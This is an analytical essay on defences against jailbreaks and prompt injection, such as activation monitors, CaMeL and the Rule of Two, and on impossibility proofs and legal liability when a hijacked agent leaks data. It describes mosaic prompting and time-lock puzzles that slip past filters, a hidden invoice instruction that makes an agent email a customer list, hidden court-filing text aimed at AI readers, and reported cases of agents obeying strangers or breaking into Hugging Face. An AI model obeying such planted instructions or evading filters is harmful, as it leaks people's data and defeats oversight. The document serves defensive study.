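A filter on the model's output can catch a harmful answer even when the request was disguised. But it can miss an answer split into pieces that are harmless on their own, a method that *LLM Censorship* (2023) calls mosaic prompting.

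Other monitors use the model's internal activity. Kadali and Papalexakis recorded the activity of each layer in eight models as the models processed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and condensed it to 20 numbers per prompt. Simple classifiers could use these numbers to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even in early layers. The researchers then used the classifiers in Llama-3.1-8B to skip any layer whose activity suggested a jailbreak with a probability above 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components of those layers blocked 61 jailbreaks.

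The test used an "abliterated" model, meaning that someone had removed its ability to refuse. This was a reasonable choice, because with a normal model nobody could tell whether a refusal came from the intervention or from the model's own training. But it also means that the 78% doesn't measure a gain over existing safety training. A normal model might already refuse most of those 78 prompts and still give in to the other 22, in which case skipping layers would add very little. It could even do harm if the skipped layers helped the model refuse.

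The researchers also counted garbled or cut-off replies as successful blocks. That is reasonable if the only aim is to withhold dangerous information, but part of the effect may come from breaking the model's ability to answer. The results table has no row for the same model without the intervention, so it is unclear how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked without it. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks and included no optimised strings or attacks adapted to the defence. Most of the 22 failures were role-plays that kept repeating their instructions.

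The method spoils only six harmless replies in 100, but because attacks are rare, the replies it spoils far outnumber the attacks it blocks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts contain 100 jailbreaks, and the method blocks 78 of them. It also spoils about 5,994 harmless replies, or about 77 for every attack blocked.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In all the defences so far, a model that has read the attacker's text still decides what to do. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the parts:

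1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A reading model extracts facts from emails and web pages. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

The reading model's answers go into variables, and the planning model never takes instructions from them. Willison proposed this two-model arrangement in 2023. It stops an attacker from adding a step to the plan, but not from changing the data that a step uses, such as the address on an outgoing message. The labels protect against such changes.

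Suppose Maria's assistant works this way, with a policy that it may send private files only to addresses that Maria provides or that are in her address book. Her mailbox contains the stranger's quote, which has a hidden instruction to forward an invoice.

| Maria's request | What the attacker can still do | What Maria loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Which tradespeople wrote this week?" | Put a false name or price in the list | Nothing |
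| "Send the roofer's invoice to the address in my accountant's last email" | Pose as the accountant and supply an address, but the assistant stops and asks Maria | She must confirm even when the address is right |
| "Do whatever the plumber's email asks" | Nothing | The assistant cannot do it |

The first program searches the mailbox, extracts names and shows a list. It contains no command to forward anything, so the theft fails however persuasive the hidden text is. The third request fails because the planning model has to write the program before the plumber's email is read, so it can't include the steps he asks for. If he asks for the side gate to be open on Thursday, Maria has to give the assistant that instruction herself.

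In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent finished, from 44.5% to 37.1% under attack and from 61.9% to 57.7% when there was no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did not reduce performance on clean tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the overall trade-off as much better than that of heuristic defences, which seems fair. However, CaMeL was not among the twelve defences in the adaptive tests, and its protection depends on the quality of the policy. If the policy is strict, Maria will get so many questions that she may start approving without reading.

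Ordinary sandboxing, which limits the traffic a program may send, is a poor substitute here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can send private data in a plausible message. It also says that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where a program's data will go.

A simpler rule needs no interpreter. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have any two of these without supervision, and counts changing things under the third as well as sending them. Applied to Maria's assistant, it leaves her a choice:

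- **No outside communication.** The assistant writes drafts and Maria sends them. The software must also block links and remote images, since EchoLeak leaked data through the address of an image.
- **No untrusted content.** The assistant reads only mail from people in her address book. It will miss the quote from a new tiler, and an attacker who takes over the plumber's account still gets in.
- **No private data.** The assistant works in a separate mailbox for tradespeople and cannot check Maria's calendar or old invoices.

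Each choice makes theft much harder but removes something people buy an email assistant for. None stops an accurate summary of a dishonest email from misleading Maria.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several theorems set limits on what any defence can achieve. Their titles tend to sound more sweeping than the results, so the assumptions matter.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, with weights α and 1 − α. This resembles the two modes that Zhang and colleagues used to explain many-shot jailbreaks. If each sentence typical of the bad component adds at least β to the evidence for it on average, then some prompt of

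$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences makes the whole model behave almost as badly as that component, with ε setting how close it must come. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, all plausible values by the researchers' own estimates, the prompt needs three sentences. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer adds only 1.4 more. In an experiment, Llama 2 13B did turn disagreeable after about three sentences.

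The first assumption, that α is above zero, is hard to avoid, because a language model gives every possible reply some probability. It is less clear that every further sentence adds evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' data for GPT-5.4, later examples appeared to add less than earlier ones. The theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not observe the real component, so they substituted a model fine-tuned to behave badly. Most importantly, the theorem proves that a prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. A product can also limit the length of prompts or add a monitor, which the theorem does not cover.

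*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot do all three of these things: leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every prompt safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and anything below 0.5 is safe. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged must not alter prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 or 0.4999. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave unchanged a prompt that scores exactly 0.5, which is not safe.

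The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but few real defences meet its conditions. Text comes in separate tokens, and a filter that blocks a prompt outright makes the kind of jump the theorem forbids. The basic result also concerns a prompt exactly on the threshold, which need not be very dangerous. In a stronger version, some prompts stay clearly unsafe, but only if danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues exempt safety training, blocklists, output filters and human review from their result.

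Ball, Gluch and colleagues use tools from cryptography to prove limits on filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can open but only after a certain amount of computation, and disguise the puzzle as ordinary text. If the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not, the filter cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. They also prove a similar result for output filters, even when the filter has more computing power than the model, provided that harmfulness itself is hard to recognise.

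These results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, but also on models built for the proofs. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may behave in a contrived way, and an ordinary chatbot does not solve long puzzles hidden in its prompt. An agent with a command line is closer to the models in the proofs, since it could decrypt a file that the filter received only in encrypted form. Companies usually want filters that are cheap to run, but such a filter will miss some attacks if the model behind it is much more capable.

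The result closest to prompt injection comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. If a model holds trusted and untrusted text in the same internal form, then the best possible guess about the source of a piece of text, when both sources are equally likely, is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

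TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, the error is 1%. For single tokens the overlap is certain, because "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. In later layers, where a token's representation also depends on its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The assumption is plausible, because even Dong and colleagues' best probes never perfectly separated tool results with injections from those without, though they came close.

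The security property in the theorem requires that a model's decisions about tools and refusals depend on what a text means, not how it is encoded. This is not quite the same as the absence of prompt injection. A model that obeyed every stranger's instruction in every encoding would meet the requirement, and one that refused all encoded text as a precaution would not. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it does not exclude a model that fails once in a million attempts.

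Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem systems in which something outside the model authorises its actions. CaMeL's interpreter authorises tool calls, so the theorem does not apply to its decision about whether to forward Maria's invoice. The theorem still applies to the model that reads the emails, which can be manipulated by an email into reporting the wrong price.

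## Who is liable when a manipulated model causes harm

No current defence stops every prompt injection, so some attacks will succeed and their victims will want compensation. No published court decision has yet settled who must pay them, so lawyers have to rely on older rules about carelessness, faulty products, delegated work and contracts, and on a few new statutes.

Suppose a furniture shop has built an agent on a model it rents from a developer. The agent enters suppliers' invoices in the accounts, and it can search the shop's files and send email. A stranger sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. Daniel, the bookkeeper, asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, and it also emails the list to that address. Maria is on the list. A week later, someone who knows what she ordered poses as the shop and gets her to pay €900 for a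 delivery that never comes.

| Defendant | Maria's main claims | What she must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Fraud, computer misuse | The stranger planted the text and caused her loss | Finding the stranger |
| The shop | Negligence, data protection, contract | The shop took too little care of her data, or broke a promise about it | The shop will blame the stranger |
| The developer | Negligence, product defect | The model was carelessly designed or defective | Product law rarely covers leaked data or lost money |
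| Daniel | Negligence | He ignored a warning or a procedure | He probably did nothing wrong |

### Is planting the text a computer crime?

The stranger meant to cause harm, so the fraud claim is simple if Maria can find them. It is less clear whether sending the invoice also counts as hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, but the stranger only sent an email, and the shop's own agent opened the files. The Act also prohibits deliberately damaging a computer by sending it commands. But it defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, and the shop still has its list. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits better, because it covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to get unauthorised access to data.

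In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing. Amazon had won a temporary order that kept Perplexity's AI browser off its site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court lifted the order because, on those facts, the user, not the tool, had accessed the site. In the invoice example, this could mean that Daniel accessed the customer list, with the shop's permission, and the stranger did not. But a court could also decide that the stranger was directing the agent when it opened the list. The Ninth Circuit case did not involve a hijacked agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the ruling covers only the federal Act and its Californian counterpart, so other claims, such as breach of a site's terms, may remain.

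OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search service, has tried to treat prompt injection as hacking. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused a rival, Pathway, of breaking the federal Act. Pathway allegedly used a practitioner's credentials and dozens of injections to extract the system's instructions, according to Bloomberg Law. The court never ruled on the accusation because OpenEvidence dropped the suit after another rival, Doximity, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025).

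OpenEvidence's separate suit against Doximity has gone further. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts let OpenEvidence's claims for computer fraud and breach of contract proceed. Such a ruling normally means only that the allegations would support a claim if they were true. Doximity also allegedly used its rival's product directly, whereas the stranger never logged in to anything.

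### Why the shop is the likeliest to pay

In a negligence claim, Maria has to show that the shop owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, sees no conceptual obstacle to applying these rules to harm caused by AI.

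Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe how people who delegate work can be careless by choosing an unsuitable agent or by failing to supervise it. Maria could allege both. The shop may have picked a model that does badly in injection tests. It also let an agent that reads strangers' invoices open the customer list and send email without anyone checking.

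Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer was careful. This rule, called vicarious liability, is hard to apply to software. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* gives the taskforce's view that an AI system has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The shop could still be liable for a mistake by Daniel, for example if the agent had shown him the outgoing email and he had approved it without reading it.

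American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a similar gap. The standard definition, cited in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), requires both sides to agree to the relationship, which software cannot do. Kolt still finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as unclear authority, but doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

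A California statute, AB 316, bars the shop from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that the statute applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. However, the shop would be blaming the stranger rather than the AI, and the statute still allows arguments about causation and foreseeability. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not settle who compensates a victim.

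In the EU, Maria's strongest claim is probably under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk, and gives people a right to compensation when a violation harms them. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that it was adequate. The shop would therefore have to justify its agent's permissions, which is easier for Maria than proving that they were careless.

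### Does the stranger's crime let the others off?

The shop's best argument is that a criminal caused the loss, using a kind of attack that nobody knows how to prevent completely. Lawyers use the term "intervening cause" for a later act that breaks the chain of causation and so relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility.

A third party's crime does not always end a defendant's liability. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant remains liable if the risk of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a storage company that leaves its door unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is the reason to lock the door. Similarly, the risk of hostile instructions is a reason to restrict an agent that reads strangers' documents.

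The answer depends partly on how precisely the shop needed to foresee the attack. Yao notes that nobody can predict exactly how an agent will cause harm, but cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that courts can ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. The shop could not have predicted the wording in the invoice, but researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week live test in which agents with email accounts obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information. A company that connects such an agent to its customer list would struggle to argue that a leak was unforeseeable.

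The shop can fairly say that no precaution would have made it completely safe. But negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect safety. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If the precaution costs *B* and lowers the chance of a loss *L* from *p₀* to *p₁*, leaving it out is careless when

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

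Suppose a leak would cost the customers €200,000 in total, and having Daniel approve every email to a new address would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 0.3%. The approvals would then prevent an expected loss of €5,400 a year. If they take 40 hours at €30 an hour, they cost €1,200, so the shop should have required them, even though a 0.3% yearly chance of a leak would remain.

Maria must also show that the missing precaution would probably have stopped this particular attack. Let *r₀* be the success rate of similar attacks without the precaution and *r₁* the rate with it. If the attacks that beat the precaution would also succeed without it, the chance that it would have stopped an attack that in fact succeeded is

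$$1 - \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

If a filter cuts the attack success rate from 5% to 3%, there is a 40% chance that it would have stopped an attack that succeeded without it. That is below the "more likely than not" standard that British and American civil courts generally apply. For an approval step that cuts the rate to 0.5%, the chance is 90%. Maria would therefore do better to complain about the agent's permissions than about a missing filter. Design rules that limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text could help a court decide what a careful company would have done, although no court has yet adopted them as a standard.

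### The developer and faulty products

The shop, unlike Maria, has a contract with the developer and may be able to use it to recover some of what it pays her. But such contracts often cap the developer's liability, and a small shop has little power to negotiate.

American product law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Gabison and Xian explain that software resembles both a product and a service, and that courts usually judge services by whether the provider took reasonable care. Even if a court treats a model as a product, a claim about its design often depends on whether a safer design was available. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Bloomberg Law that people have found it extremely hard to train a model to enforce the guardrails they want, and that difficulty would help the developer's defence. But some models resisted injection far better than others in Gray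 Swan's tests, so a claimant could argue that safer designs exist. American product law also generally excludes purely financial losses such as Maria's €900.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The preamble, in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), counts software, including AI systems, as a product even when people use it over the internet.

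Several provisions would help the victim of an injection:

- **Cybersecurity.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires, and a court must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account.
- **Outside attackers.** A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) applies this to a hacker who exploits a vulnerability.
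- **Proof.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.
- **Contracts.** The manufacturer cannot use its terms to limit what it owes the injured person.

A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence looks weak for prompt injection because it does not cover defects that could be discovered but not fixed. The developer would have a better argument that the product was not defective, since people cannot rightly expect complete immunity from a well-known weakness. The directive does not specify how a court should decide this.

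Maria's claim would nevertheless fail, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that the product was defective in each case:

| What the hidden instruction does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Sends Maria's address to a stranger | No, a privacy infringement is not enough by itself |
| Leads to her paying €900 to a fraudster | No, the loss is purely financial |
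| Makes her own assistant delete family photos that she cannot recover | Yes, if she did not use them for work |
| Makes the shop's agent delete the shop's accounts | No, these are professional data and only people can claim |
| Makes a home assistant damage her boiler | Yes, this is damage to her property |

EU countries also had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws needed to give the directive effect between private parties. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) that national law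 therefore still governs claims outside the product liability directive.

The UK's strict liability rules usually cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed extending them to software. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year.

The EU AI Act could make a defect easier to prove in some cases, because the liability directive requires courts to presume that a high-risk system is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Act requires these systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their behaviour, including with inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, so the requirement would cover a model that scores CVs, which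 might contain hidden instructions. It would not normally cover the shop's invoice agent.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and protecting their models from cyberattack.

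### What courts have decided so far

Most cases about chatbots and agents involve no outside manipulation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation. The decision would help Maria if the shop tried to treat its agent as a separate party. But nobody had tricked Air Canada's chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to consider an attacker's share of the blame.

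The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave to a policyholder. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages In Unauthorized Practice Of Law* reports that the policyholder had already settled her claim, but made 58 court filings with ChatGPT's help to try to undo the settlement.

Several newer suits concern the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes two of them. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed one, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer access law, and Florida's attorney general filed the other. California sued in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the state wants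 OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem other laboratories share.

These suits could establish whether a company is liable for what its agents do on their own. They are less likely to settle Maria's case, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents at Hugging Face, while the shop ran an agent on someone else's model. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

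Only a few cases involve deliberate manipulation of a model, and they concern the manipulator. Besides the OpenEvidence suits, a Connecticut case involved a man without a lawyer who hid instructions in his court filings. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes the court's finding that tiny white text directed any AI model reading a filing to agree with him. The court took away his right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The court imposed this penalty for misconduct in a lawsuit and did not rule on who compensates the victim of an injection.

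### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Yao's framework, from June 2026, would have courts decide responsibility from the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's requests, the agent's steps, its tool calls and any approvals. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal? Yes, Daniel asked it to process the invoices.
2. Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act? No, emailing the customer list does nothing to process an invoice.
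3. Did the agent have permission for the act? Yes, it could open files and send email.
4. Did it take a high-risk action without confirmation? Yes, the email affected other people and nobody could take it back.

Yao calls this pattern "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee abandoning a delivery round for a private trip. The employer is not liable for an accident during that trip. By analogy, the user would not be liable for the leak, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent leave its task without checking with anyone.

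A log would be useful evidence in an injection case because it would show that the hidden instruction came from an invoice, even if the model mistook it for a request from Daniel. The rest of Yao's framework fits less well. None of its four example cases involves an outside attacker, whereas the stranger gave the shop's agent a new goal, so the agent did not drift by itself. Putting all the liability on the developer would also ignore the shop's decision to let the agent send customer data without approval. Yao elsewhere allows courts to blame whoever deployed an agent without proper controls, which would suit this case better.

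The company that keeps the log may also be the one Maria is suing. Yao suggests that courts should hold missing or incomplete records against whoever controlled them. Yao also recommends that agents ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, but acknowledges that users may come to approve everything out of habit. Nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

Other scholars would hold the provider strictly liable, whether or not it was careless. Gabison and Xian argue on economic grounds that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, and users often cannot detect or repair a faulty model. The objection is that a provider cannot predict how customers will use its model. The same model could leak a customer list at one shop and do no harm at another, where it can only read invoices. In the invoice case, the shop could have prevented the loss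 for €1,200 a year, perhaps for much less than the developer could have.

Gabison and Xian also recommend that providers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable when there is no contract. This could work well between a developer and a large company, which can bargain over the price of taking on the risk. It does not help Maria directly, because she is not a party to the contract.

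Insurance or a compensation fund could pay Maria without a long dispute over fault. Yao cites AI liability policies that an insurer launched for small businesses in March 2026, and suggests lower premiums for systems with better safeguards. Without such incentives, an insured shop would have less reason to be careful. Insurers also rely on most customers not having losses at the same time, but one new injection technique could work against thousands of companies that use the same model.
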